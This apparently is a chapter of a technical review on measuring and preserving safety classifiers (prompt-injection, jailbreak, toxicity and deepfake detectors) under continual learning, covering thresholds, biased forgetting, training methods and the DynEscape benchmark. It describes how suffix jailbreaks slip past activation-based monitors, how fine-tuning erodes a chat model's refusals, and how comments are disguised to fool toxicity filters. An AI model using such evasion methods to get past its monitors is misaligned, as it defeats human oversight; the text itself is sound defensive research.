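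On a test set that is half harmful, two very different classifiers can both have 70% accuracy. The first catches 45% of harmful items and allows 95% of acceptable ones, while the second catches 95% of harmful items and allows 45% of acceptable ones. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful. The first classifier misses 55 harmful comments and wrongly flags 495 acceptable ones. The second misses only 5 but wrongly flags 5,445, more than half of all comments.

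If an update turned the second classifier into the first, test accuracy would stay at 70% and measured forgetting would be zero, even though recall would have fallen by 50 points. A developer therefore needs one matrix for recall and another for the false-positive rate, where an increase means worse performance.

*PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark by Shire and Kim (2026), shows both failures in the same prompt-injection detector. To build the detector, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, mostly on general prompts. They tested it on four specialised fields, with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts in each. The accuracy column below can be calculated from the other two.

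| Field | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 99.9% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Legal | 99.2% | 25.4% | 86.9% |
| Finance | 100.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 70.3% |

The detector missed more than half of the attacks in the code domain but rarely flagged harmless code. In the legal domain, it caught nearly all attacks but blocked a quarter of the harmless texts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.889 over all four domains, and readers could not tell from that score how different the two problems were.

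These are averages over five training runs that differed only in their random seed. The legal false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 19.8 points across runs, so Shire and Kim treat it as evidence of over-blocking but not as a precise estimate. The code result is somewhat more reliable, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points in recall. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies caught 91.6% of the code attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, so the attacks were not inherently hard to detect.

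GPT-4o-mini wrote all the attacks in these four fields, while the harmless texts came from existing collections such as court cases and computer code. The detector may have relied partly on any resulting difference in style, which would inflate its recall. Shire and Kim also didn't train any detector on one domain after another, so their results don't measure forgetting. The detector may never have learned to recognise attacks in code.

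### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Most classifiers output a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system flags an input. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Comparing the recall of two classifiers is therefore fair only at the same false-positive rate, which the operator can fix in advance.

For a budget α, the threshold is the score that a share α of harmless examples exceeds:

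τ_α = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

Here s(x) is the classifier's score for input x, C is a set of harmless examples used for calibration, and Q₁₋α is the value below which a share 1 − α of their scores fall. To flag no more than 1% of 1,000 harmless comments (α = 0.01), the operator sets the threshold just below the ten highest scores. The result to report is the share of harmful items that score above the threshold.

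The allowed false-positive rate has to be low when most inputs are harmless. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Meta's PromptGuard, a detector of malicious prompts, at its default threshold. PromptGuard caught 22.8% of prompt injections at a false-positive rate of 2.9%. The paper describes even that rate as too high, since few providers would want to block 3% of harmless use.

ROC-AUC can't replace recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. ROC-AUC is then 0.92, a high score, but recall at a false-positive rate of 5% is zero, because the threshold has to be above every attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that several models with strong ROC-AUC were much less attractive at low false-positive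 rates.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a case very similar to this example. It tests detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model answer requests it should refuse. The detectors look for signs of an attack in the model's internals, such as its activations. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless reference prompts.

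Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve families of jailbreaks on four language models. One family, SAA, adds a specially constructed suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3, the detector MTK had a ROC-AUC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of the attacks with a 5% false-positive budget. On Llama-2, recall rose from 11.4% to 100% when the measured false-positive rate increased from 5.4% to 7.6%. The attacks had nearly identical scores just below the threshold, so a small change in the threshold determined whether the detector caught almost none or all of them.

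With a 1% budget, no detector that used the language model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families, even though their average ROC-AUC was as high as 0.962. The attackers in this study didn't adapt to the detectors, so recall would probably be lower against attackers who did.

### Why thresholds need to be checked after an update

A threshold can stop giving the intended false-positive rate when the traffic changes, even if the classifier stays the same. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. The small calibration set explains some deviation from 5%, but they estimate that chance would rarely produce a rate above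 about 9%.

They then set the threshold on prompts from real users instead. The false-positive rate on ToxicChat returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but recall fell. On Llama-2, MTK's average recall dropped from 96.5% with the Dolly threshold to 57.0% with the new one. The earlier recall was high partly because the detector's false-positive rate was far above its target.

Updating the classifier is a second reason to recheck the threshold, because training changes the scores. In the earlier example with four comments, the acceptable comment with no features scored −1 at the start and −0.538 after the first training step. With a threshold of −0.75, the classifier would have allowed the comment before that step and flagged it afterwards, although neither the comment nor the policy had changed.

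Even retraining on the same data can change the threshold a developer would choose. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa, another language model, five times with different random seeds and each time chose the threshold with the best F1 score on a validation set. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. However, F1 was nearly the same over a wide range of thresholds, and the detectors performed similarly at the chosen ones, so the variation alone doesn't show that reusing an old threshold would have caused much harm.

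It makes sense to test an updated classifier with both its old threshold and a newly calibrated one. The old threshold shows what would happen if the operator released it without recalibrating. The new one shows how well the classifier can still separate harmful from acceptable content within the budget. If recall is low with the old threshold but recovers with the new one, the classifier can still recognise the old domain.

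Calibration should use different harmless examples from the final test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same harmless examples it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors because an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance. The number of examples also matters, because a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 200 examples depends on only two of them.

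In domain-incremental learning, the classifier isn't told which domain an input comes from, so the operator can't simply set a separate threshold for each domain. A benchmark that calibrates a threshold in every domain and reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate therefore uses information that isn't available in deployment. In *PIDS-Bench*, DistilBERT had a false-positive rate of 0.2% on medical texts and 25.4% on legal texts at the same threshold of 0.5. A fair test uses one threshold for the whole mixture and reports false-positive and false-negative rates for each domain.

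Recalibration can't fix every problem. At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa wrongly flagged 31.4% of the harmless prompts about security and related topics that Shire and Kim had drawn from public datasets. Changing the threshold while keeping F1 on the ordinary test at 0.95 or higher could lower this rate only to 22.6% on average. In one training run, about a third of all the harmless prompts designed to resemble attacks scored 0.9 or higher. Most of the errors that Sahoo and colleagues found after adding noise to embeddings were also confident.

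Tehabsim and colleagues also show that recall can fall for some attack families even when the developer recalibrates after a change. They replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks and, as a control, replaced the same number with ordinary harmful prompts.

| Language model | SAA recall, control | SAA recall, SAA-like prompts | Other families, control | Other families, SAA-like prompts |
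|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

The figures use a 5% budget, and the columns for other families give the average recall over the remaining eleven. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change fixed the weakness against SAA but lowered average recall on the other families by 6 to 7 points. On Mistral, it didn't help against SAA, and the detector lost most of its ability to catch the other attacks. A test with SAA prompts alone would have missed this loss. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the reference prompts and rebuilt the detector's scoring component, which isn't sequential fine-tuning, but running the same test for each attack family would be useful after any update.

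### Forgetting that affects some groups more than others

A score for a whole domain can also hide differences within it. Suppose two groups are the targets of equal numbers of insults, and a filter catches 90% of the insults aimed at each. After an update, it catches 85% for the first group and 60% for the second. Recall falls by 17.5 points overall, but it falls six times as much for the second group as for the first.

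Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, introduced the term "biased forgetting" and a metric for it. They studied language models that receive safety training before training on other tasks. The models forgot more of their safety training in this order than in the reverse order, and they disproportionately forgot safety information about certain groups. The work concerns language models in general, but developers can apply the idea to a safety classifier by calculating forgetting separately for each group.

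Later work on deepfake detectors tracks inequality between groups by a different method. Das, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Fake It*, trained detectors on 11 datasets of real and fake faces in chronological order. The training data had only the labels "real" and "fake", but the test images also had annotations for age, gender and skin tone. After each update, Das and colleagues measured four kinds of inequality:

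- demographic parity compares the share of images flagged as fake in each group
- equal opportunity compares recall
- equalised odds compares both recall and the false-positive rate
- overall accuracy equality compares accuracy

Equalised odds is the most informative of these fairness measures for a safety classifier because it compares both false positive and false negative rates across groups. Das and colleagues note that demographic parity can be misleading on its own, because two groups can have equal shares of flagged images even if many of the flags are wrong.

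The gap between groups at one moment doesn't measure how much more the classifier has forgotten for one group than for another. If an update lowers recall from 90% to 70% for one group and leaves it at 70% for another, the gap disappears even though only the first group was affected. If recall instead falls from 90% to 80% for one group and from 80% to 70% for the other, the gap is still 10 points, although the forgetting is equal. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs each group's scores from before and after the update.

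Das and colleagues found that losses in accuracy typically came with greater inequality, and that fairness rarely improved over time. Some earlier studies had concluded that continual learning can make models fairer. Das and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to narrower measurements, since two of those studies looked only at equal opportunity or only at differences in accuracy. They also object that a third study presented demographic groups to the model one after another, which is unlikely to happen with real data.

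Das and colleagues conclude that uneven forgetting is only partly due to some groups having too few examples in the training data. They suggest that the way the detectors represent faces internally also contributes. If they are right, collecting more images of the groups most affected may not be enough to protect them.

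## Which training methods are used to keep old domains, and how do they work?

The main difference between the methods is what they keep from the old domains.

| Method | What it keeps | What it does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old examples, or features computed from them | Trains on them again |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | The old weights and an importance score for each | Penalises changes to important weights |
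| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | A copy of the old model | Penalises changes in its outputs on new data |
| Gradient episodic memory (GEM) | Old examples | Corrects updates that would raise the loss on them |
| S-Prompts, MoP-CLIP, SOYO | A small component per domain and a summary of each domain's features | Chooses or mixes components at test time |
| DUCT | One merged model | Adds each new domain's weight changes to it |
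| Frozen experts | Whole networks and the features they computed | Trains a small classifier on all the features |

### Replay

Replay adds stored examples from old domains to the new training data. In the four-comment example, two steps of training on the slang comment and the Ke$ha comment made the classifier miss "you id!ot". With replay, the operator would have stored the two old comments and would add their gradients to each step.

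At the start, "you id!ot" has an error of −0.27 and the old acceptable comment has an error of +0.27. Summed over these two comments and the two new ones, the gradients are (0.23, −0.73, −0.27) for the weights and −0.23 for the bias. A step of size 2 moves the weights to (0.54, 1.46, 1.54) and the bias to −0.54. After a second step, the classifier labels all four comments correctly, as the middle row shows.

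| Stored comments | Weights | Bias | Old harmful | Old acceptable | New harmful | New acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.74, 2.03, 1.00) | −0.71 | −0.44 | −0.71 | 1.32 | −1.44 |
| Both | (−0.11, 2.03, 1.89) | −1.35 | 0.43 | −1.35 | 0.68 | −1.46 |
| Only the acceptable one | (−0.51, 2.27, 1.00) | −1.28 | −0.79 | −1.28 | 0.99 | −1.79 |

The last four columns are scores after two steps. Replay helps mostly by raising the third weight, for masked insults, from 1 to 1.89. Without replay, this weight would stay at 1 because the new comments contain no masked insults. The Ke$ha comment lowers the weight on symbols, and the stored insult trains the classifier to rely on the insult itself instead.

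The last row shows that a badly chosen memory can be worse than none. The stored acceptable comment lowers the bias, and there is no stored insult to raise it again, so "you id!ot" gets a lower score than it did without replay. A random sample of a site's traffic would be almost entirely acceptable comments, so an operator who fills the memory this way could lose recall. It seems safer to reserve part of the memory for harmful examples from each domain.

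A variant called dark experience replay (DER) also stores the scores that the old model gave to each example. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, adapted several continual-learning methods to language models, and their version of DER minimises

L = L_new + λ · E₍ₓ,𝓏₎∼B [ ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² ],

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, B is the memory, z is the stored score, f_θ(x) is the current score and λ sets how much the memory counts. The stored scores contain more information than the labels, because they show how close each example was to the boundary. The disadvantage is that DER also preserves the old model's mistakes, since this formula doesn't use the correct labels of the stored examples.

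Feature replay preserves the model's internal representation of the stored items. In Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, a toxicity detector trains on a mixture of new comments and a few representative old ones. An extra loss term compares the features that the old and current detectors compute for each stored comment. For one domain with N stored comments, the term is

L_align = −(1/N) Σⱼ cos(fⱼ_old, fⱼ_cur) + log Σₖ exp(cos(fₖ_old, fₖ_cur)),

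where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two feature vectors point in the same direction. The aim is to keep the old features, but the formula as printed doesn't do this. If all stored comments have the same similarity, the loss equals log N, whether that similarity is 1 or 0. A standard contrastive loss would also compare each comment's old features with the current features of the other comments, and this is probably what they meant. Removing the term lowered the detector's final accuracy by 1.6 points, so the version they ran probably did preserve something useful.

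### Elastic weight consolidation

EWC needs no old examples once training on a domain has finished. It gives each weight an importance score and penalises later changes to the important ones:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ_old)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i. It measures how strongly the model's predictions on the old data respond to a small change in that weight. The penalty resembles the curvature formula for forgetting, ½ · Δθᵀ H Δθ, but it keeps only one number per weight and so ignores how weights interact.

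The four comments show why interactions matter. For a logistic classifier, each comment adds p(1 − p) times the square of a feature to the Fisher information for that feature's weight. The average over the two old comments is 0.098 for symbols, 0 for slang, 0.098 for masked insults and 0.197 for the bias. EWC therefore lets the slang weight change freely, which is correct because neither old comment contains slang.

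But the classifier could also safely lower the symbols weight by 1 and raise the insult weight by 1. These changes cancel out for "you id!ot", and the other old comment has neither feature. EWC penalises both changes anyway. Training with EWC also doesn't push the insult weight up, so it stays at 1, and the scores of "you id!ot" and the Ke$ha comment always differ by 1. If λ is too small, both scores end up below zero and the classifier misses the insult. If λ is very large, the Ke$ha comment stays almost on the boundary. With a value in between, the classifier can label all four comments correctly, but with smaller margins than replay allows.

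An operator without old examples also can't easily find the right λ, because they have no data on which to measure forgetting. Published results for EWC vary widely. In ContiGuard's toxicity comparison, EWC scored about a point higher than sequential fine-tuning. In the S-Prompts paper, its accuracy on a sequence of five deepfake domains was 50.59%, roughly chance.

### Learning without forgetting

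LwF uses distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The operator keeps a frozen copy of the old model, runs it on the new training data, and penalises the updated model for departing from the copy's outputs. Alssum and colleagues compare the last layer of internal features instead of the outputs:

L = L_new + β · Eₓ∼new [ ‖h_θ(x) − h_old(x)‖² ]

Here h_θ(x) and h_old(x) are the features that the current and old models compute for a new input x, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

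LwF stores no user data, but in domain-incremental learning its distillation conflicts with the new labels wherever the old model is wrong. The old model gives the slang comment a 27% probability of being harmful, which is the mistake the update should correct. Training on the label pushes the probability up, while distillation on the old model's outputs pulls it back towards 27%. This conflict is less of a problem in task-incremental learning, where the old task can have its own outputs that the new labels don't contradict.

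Distillation helps a little with the Ke$ha comment. The old model gives it a probability of 50%, so the penalty discourages the classifier from pushing the weight on symbols far below zero. But neither new comment contains a masked insult, so the penalty doesn't directly check how the model classifies one. LwF should work better when the new inputs resemble the old ones and the old model already handles most of them well. In ContiGuard's comparison on disguised toxic comments, LwF performed worse than sequential fine-tuning.

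### Gradient episodic memory

GEM, by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, stores old examples and uses them to check each update. If the gradient on the new data interferes with the gradient on an earlier domain's stored examples (their dot product is negative), GEM replaces it with the closest gradient that doesn't interfere with any earlier domain. A cheaper version, A-GEM, makes a single comparison with the average gradient over the stored examples. If the dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

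g′ = g_new − (g_new · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) · g_old

In the example, the new gradient at the start is (0.5, −0.73, 0) for the weights and −0.23 for the bias. The old comments have a combined gradient of (−0.27, 0, −0.27) for the weights and 0 for the bias. The dot product of the two gradients is −0.13, so A-GEM changes the new gradient to (0.25, −0.73, −0.25) for the weights and leaves the bias at −0.23. The weight on symbols then falls only to 0.5, and the weight on masked insults rises to 1.5. After this one step, the classifier gets all four comments right, although the Ke$ha comment is just below the boundary, at −0.04.

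Alssum and colleagues write that the correction ensures that the loss on the stored examples doesn't increase, but this is only true for very small steps. In the example, the loss on the old pair rises from 0.63 to 0.67, still well below the 0.95 it reaches without the correction. The check is also less informative in a fully trained deep network, where the old gradient is close to zero. If the stored examples don't represent the old domain well, an update can pass the check and still worsen performance on that domain.

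The same families of methods can preserve a chat model's refusals, which is a different goal from preserving a classifier's verdicts. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on maths problems, harmful prompts succeeded 66.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 44.8% with EWC and 0.5% with DER. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned a chat model on medicine, law and code in turn. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 85.2 with a method that mainly steers updates away from directions important for safety.

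### One component per domain

Another approach is to keep the old parameters fixed and train new ones for each domain. In *S-Prompts Learning with Pre-trained Transformers*, Wang, Huang and Hong (2022) start with a large pretrained image model and never change its weights. For each domain they train a prompt, here a short sequence of numerical vectors that the model processes along with the image. Each domain also gets its own classifier. In the version that uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, a second prompt on the text side produces this classifier. That version adds only 0.03% to the parameter count per domain.

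Since the model isn't told which domain an image comes from, it has to choose a prompt. After training on a domain, S-Prompts groups the features of its training images into five clusters and stores the centre of each. At test time, it picks the domain with the nearest centre:

s* = argminₛ minₖ ‖f(x) − cₛ,ₖ‖

Here f(x) is the features that the unmodified model extracts from the image, and cₛ,ₖ is centre k of domain s. The model then processes the image again with the chosen prompt. Wang and colleagues report that choosing the domain adds about 2.5 milliseconds to the 9.4 milliseconds CLIP takes per image.

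They measured how much wrong domain choices hurt performance by comparing this method with a version given the correct domain, using a benchmark of five deepfake domains.

| | GauGAN | BigGAN | WildDeepfake | WhichFaceReal | SAN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, domain given | 99.85% | 99.50% | 82.21% | 96.50% | 85.56% | 92.72% |
| Accuracy, nearest centre | 99.30% | 96.75% | 82.06% | 96.25% | 68.89% | 88.65% |
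| Images assigned to the correct domain | 74% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 66% | 80% |

Choosing the wrong prompt reduces accuracy much more in some domains than in others. About a quarter of GauGAN images got the wrong prompt, but accuracy fell by only half a point. About a third of SAN images got the wrong prompt, and accuracy fell by almost 17 points. This is probably because some domains are close substitutes for each other. A model trained only on GauGAN was 87.75% accurate on BigGAN, but only around 50% on the other three domains. Even choosing a domain at random gave an average accuracy of 80.12%.

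The SAN result is uncertain because the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 90 images, which would make the drop a difference of 15 images. Such a small set has little effect on accuracy pooled over all test images, which falls only from 92.51% to 91.54%. This explains why Wang and colleagues could conclude that their method almost closes the gap. For a safety classifier, the drop on SAN would matter more than the pooled figure, because attackers can choose the domain.

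Separate prompts also don't fully prevent forgetting. Accuracy on BigGAN was 98.88% immediately after training on it and 96.75% after training on three more domains, although its prompt hadn't changed. Each new domain adds more centres, so an image from an earlier domain has more chances to be matched with the wrong prompt.

### Inputs from unseen domains

S-Prompts always chooses a known domain, even for an image that is unlike all of them. *MoP-CLIP* (Nicolas, Chiaroni and colleagues, 2023) mixes several prompts for such images. For each domain and label, it stores the average features of the training images (a prototype) and the mean and spread of their distances from it. If a new image's distance from the nearest prototype is below the 94th percentile of the distribution fitted to those distances, the image counts as familiar and gets a single prompt, as in S-Prompts.

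If the distance is greater, MoP-CLIP classifies the image once with every domain's prompt and takes a weighted average:

p(y|x) = Σₛ wₛ · p(y|x, s)

The weight wₛ depends on how typical the image's distance from domain s is among that domain's own images, and the weights sum to 1. Classifying an unfamiliar input requires one pass through the model for each domain, so it becomes slower as the number of domains grows.

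MoP-CLIP was 82.02% accurate on three deepfake generators that neither method had trained on, compared with 76.79% for S-Prompts. The two were about equal on the five known domains. The gain on unseen domains is probably a little too high, because Nicolas and colleagues chose the 94% threshold using results on this benchmark, including its unseen domains. With the same threshold, the gain was 2.4 points on one object-recognition benchmark and 0.6 on another.

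Averaging the prompts for every image did slightly better than MoP-CLIP on unseen domains, at 83.61%, but reduced accuracy on known domains to 67.55%. The threshold therefore matters a great deal, and an operator would have to set it without knowing what the next domain looks like.

### Training the domain selector

In *Boosting Domain Incremental Learning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) present SOYO, which keeps separate parameters for each domain and trains a small network to choose between them. They argue that existing methods choose less accurately as the number of domains grows. S-Prompts chooses using distances between the pretrained model's features, which weren't trained to tell domains apart. According to Das and colleagues, SOYO's selector combines features from early layers, which contain spatial detail, with features from later layers, which contain more of the image's meaning.

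A selector that trains on one domain after another can itself forget. SOYO's solution is a form of replay for the selector. According to the supplement to *Boosting Domain Incremental Learning*, it compresses each domain's features into a Gaussian mixture:

p(z) = Σₖ λₖ · N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

Each component of the mixture is a Gaussian with a weight λₖ, a centre μₖ and a covariance matrix Σₖ, which describes its shape. When a new domain arrives, SOYO draws artificial features from the stored mixtures and trains the selector on these and the new domain's real features, so it doesn't need to store the old images.

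The S-Prompts results show roughly how much a better selector could help. Always choosing the correct domain's prompt would raise average accuracy from 88.65% to 92.72%, with most of the gain on SAN. It would add almost nothing on WildDeepfake, where accuracy is only 82% even with the correct prompt. A domain selector also can't choose correctly for an input from a domain it has never seen, so SOYO doesn't remove the need for something like MoP-CLIP's mixing.

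Keeping domains separate also prevents transfer from earlier domains to later ones. *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) compares prompts alone with a method that adds inherited adapters, which are small trainable modules inside the network. On the same five deepfake domains, the method with adapters was more accurate by 1.5 points on GauGAN, the first in the sequence, and by 6.75 points on WhichFaceReal, the fourth. Later domains may gain more from inheritance, but this result doesn't prove it, because prompts alone left much less room for improvement on GauGAN.

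### Merging models

DUCT, by Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Consolidation for Pre-Trained Model-Based Domain-Incremental Learning*, avoids choosing a domain's parameters by combining all domains in one network. It fine-tunes a copy of the same pretrained network on each domain and records how the weights changed. This difference, δₖ = φₖ − φ₀, is called a task vector, where φ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and φₖ for the weights after training on domain k. DUCT then adds the task vectors together:

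φ_merged = φ₀ + α · Σₖ Simₖ · δₖ

α is a fixed scaling factor. To calculate Simₖ, DUCT computes the average features of each class in domain k, once with the pretrained network and once with the fine-tuned one, and takes the cosine similarity between the two. Since it can add each task vector to the running total, it needs to hold at most two networks in memory, however many domains there are.

A simplified version of merging classifies all four comments correctly. Starting from the same weights each time, two steps on the old pair change the weights by (0.76, 0, 0.76) and the bias by −0.31, while two steps on the new pair change the weights by (−1.74, 2.03, 0) and the bias by +0.29. Adding both sets of changes to the starting point gives weights of (0.02, 2.03, 1.76) and a bias of −1.02. Together, the changes reduce the weight on symbols from 1 to 0.02. In a deep network, however, the effect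 of changing one layer depends on the others, so the sum of two useful changes may not be useful.

The similarity factor could also be a problem for a safety classifier. If a domain requires large changes to the network's features, Simₖ tends to be lower, so DUCT gives that domain's task vector less weight. An entirely new type of disguise might therefore influence the merged network less than a minor variation of an old one.

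After merging, the old classifiers no longer match the network's features. DUCT keeps a separate set of classifier weights for each domain and retrains the newest set on the current data. It has no old data for retraining the others, so it estimates them from the newest set, using similarities between classes. It then blends these estimates with the old weights. For example, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a classifier for lions in clip art can help reconstruct one for lions in photographs.

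This makes sense for a benchmark with hundreds of object classes, but a safety classifier has only "harmful" and "acceptable". These two labels provide little information about how the features of one disguise correspond to those of another. DUCT finished well below sequential fine-tuning in ContiGuard's toxicity comparison, which is consistent with this concern. Difficulty adapting an image method to a text model might also explain the result.

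### Frozen experts with a combined classifier

A system can also run several networks on every input and combine their features, instead of choosing one component or merging them all. *Domain-Incremental Audio Classification Using Domain-Specific Experts and Prototype Classifier* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does this for the public audio challenge mentioned earlier. The system must recognise ten types of sound, such as alarms and barking, in three domains that arrive in sequence. At each stage it may use only the current domain's audio and any models and features it saved earlier.

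Their system contains five networks, or experts, each trained at one stage and then frozen. Each expert converts a sound clip into 2,048 numbers. The system scales each expert's output to the same length, so that no expert dominates, and joins the outputs into a vector g of 10,240 numbers. A small classifier holds one trained vector P_c, the prototype, for each type of sound c. It calculates the cosine similarity between g and every prototype and converts the results into probabilities:

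p(c) = exp(cos(g, P_c)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(g, Pⱼ)/τ)

τ is a trained number that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the closest prototype. This final classifier trains only on saved features, so it can use old domains without their audio.

However, the saved features are incomplete. Clips from the second domain passed through only three experts, and their audio is no longer available by the time the last two experts exist. Park and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the last two experts' features from the first three, using clips from the third domain, where all five are available. They then apply the network to the second domain. This assumes that the experts' features are related in the same way in both domains, which is least likely when the domains are very different. *Parameter Isolation with Domain-Specific Experts for Incremental Audio Classification* (2026)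 also generates the missing features for the same challenge.

Park and colleagues also use generated replay for some of the experts. They start with random noise and adjust it until a frozen expert classifies it as a chosen type of sound and the expert's internal statistics match those from its training. They then mix these artificial examples into the next expert's training data.

Their best combination of systems reached an average accuracy of 78.4% on their own development tests, compared with 45.5% for the challenge's official model. Much of this improvement seems to come from having more and better experts. With only three, one for each domain, accuracy was 63.5%.

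Park and colleagues' claim that frozen experts give "zero forgetting" is true of each expert's weights, but the complete system can still forget, because its output also depends on how the final classifier combines the experts' features. That classifier is trained only on examples from the second and third domains, since the challenge doesn't provide audio from the first. The reported tests also cover only those two domains, so they don't measure how well the system still performs on the first.

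A safety classifier could use the same design with saved features of old comments, but the experts would have to stay frozen for as long as the operator relied on those features. Because every expert would run on every input, each new domain would also permanently increase the compute needed for moderation.

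## How was the DynEscape toxicity benchmark built, and what did it show?

Several of the toxicity results in the previous section, including the small gain from EWC and the low scores of LwF and DUCT, come from one dataset, DynEscape. Kang and colleagues built it in 2024 using nine ways of disguising English comments, and treated each disguise as a domain. They used it again in 2026 to test ContiGuard. In both papers, they claim to be the first to study continual learning for toxicity detection, although earlier benchmark studies had already updated moderation classifiers step by step. The score they report for sequential fine-tuning differs by almost 14 points between the two papers, which greatly affects what the benchmark seems to show.

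### Construction

The comments come from Jigsaw, a public collection of about 223,000 English comments with toxicity labels. Acceptable comments outnumber toxic ones by nearly ten to one, so Kang and colleagues drew 20,000 of each. They also removed words that a spellchecker didn't recognise, which probably included many that real users had already disguised.

They then chose about 5,600 words worth disguising, using four methods:

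- swear words and other "bad words" from online lists (2,900 words)
- words that Perspective API, Google's toxicity detector, rates as toxic on their own (1,100)
- words that raise a comment's Perspective score (1,500)
- words that occur unusually often in toxic comments (1,100)

For the third method, they compared each comment's score with and without the word w and took the average over T_w, the set of comments that contain it:

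E_w = (1/|T_w|) · Σ [s(t) − s(t without w)]

Here s(t) is Perspective's score for comment t. If removing "idiot" lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 in one comment and from 0.7 to 0.5 in another, the average drop, E_w, is 0.4. Any word with a positive E_w qualifies.

The fourth method scores each word w by the ratio p(w, toxic) / (p(w) · p(toxic)), which is 1 if the word and the label are unrelated. In a balanced dataset, a word that appears only in toxic comments scores 2. This method can select harmless words that happen to occur in insults.

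A program then disguised the comments in one of nine ways:

| Disguise | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Adds symbols inside words | idi+ot |
| Repeat | Repeats letters | iddiot |
| Swap | Exchanges letters | idoit |
| Remove | Deletes letters | idot |
| Homoglyph | Uses characters that look similar | id10t |
| Maskword | Hides letters behind symbols | i*iot |
| Abbreviation | Uses abbreviations or slang | BTM for "bite me" |
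| Distract | Puts random harmless words in front | "apple earth" |
| Authorization | Puts an expert's self-introduction in front | "I am a scientist" |

The program gave each disguised comment to a detector. If the detector misclassified it, the comment went into the pool for the benchmark. Otherwise the program tried again, with a limit of five attempts. Each disguise has 2,584 training, 430 validation and 1,294 test comments, and no comment appears under two disguises.

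The program disguised acceptable comments in the same way as toxic ones. Without this step, a classifier could get every label right by flagging anything that looked disguised, and it would then also flag a harmless comment about Ke$ha. The amount of disguise might still partly reveal the label, because the procedure as printed disguises all the selected words but only a random share of the others, and toxic comments presumably contain more of the selected words.

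To check that the disguises preserved the meaning, three master's students compared 50 comments per disguise with the originals. Their average score for consistency was 0.88 out of 1. They didn't rate whether the disguised comments looked natural. *TaeBench*, a dataset of attacks on toxicity detectors, has stricter requirements. An attack must fool the detector, be reasonably grammatical, look natural and still be toxic. Out of 940,000 attacks generated with more than 20 published methods, only 264,000 remained after filtering. Some of DynEscape's disguises probably wouldn't easily meet the requirement to look natural, since in one printed example punctuation breaks up two of the three words in "you are dumb".

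### Effects of the filter

The scores of existing detectors are hard to interpret, because any detector used to filter the comments will do badly on them by construction. Kang and colleagues don't name the filter in the 2024 paper. In the ContiGuard paper, they give "safety-aligned LLama3" as an example, so they may have used others too.

| Detector | Accuracy on original comments | Accuracy on disguised comments |
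|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 84.91% | 40.37% |
| ChatGPT | 82.59% | 61.21% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.57% | 62.53% |
| Perspective API | 87.37% | 64.73% |
| ToxBERT | 72.09% | 61.69% |

Half of the comments are toxic, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Llama 3 scores well below that, as expected of a model that was used to filter the comments. If it had been the only filter and had given the same answers to the same question, its accuracy would be zero. Its drop of 44.5 points is the largest in the comparison, but it is little evidence of how well Llama 3 would handle disguised comments in general. The ContiGuard paper leaves both Llama 3 and ChatGPT out of the corresponding table.

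Perspective's score also depends partly on how the benchmark was built. Two of the four methods for choosing which words to disguise used Perspective, so the disguises hide many of the words that most affect its score.

The filter also affects the acceptable comments, which entered the benchmark only if the detector classified them as toxic. Every comment's label is therefore the opposite of the detector's verdict, at least at the time of selection. A classifier trained on these comments could in principle do well by learning which features the detector responded to and giving the opposite answer. This shortcut, of a kind Fomin found in prompt datasets, wouldn't help with comments that hadn't gone through the filter.

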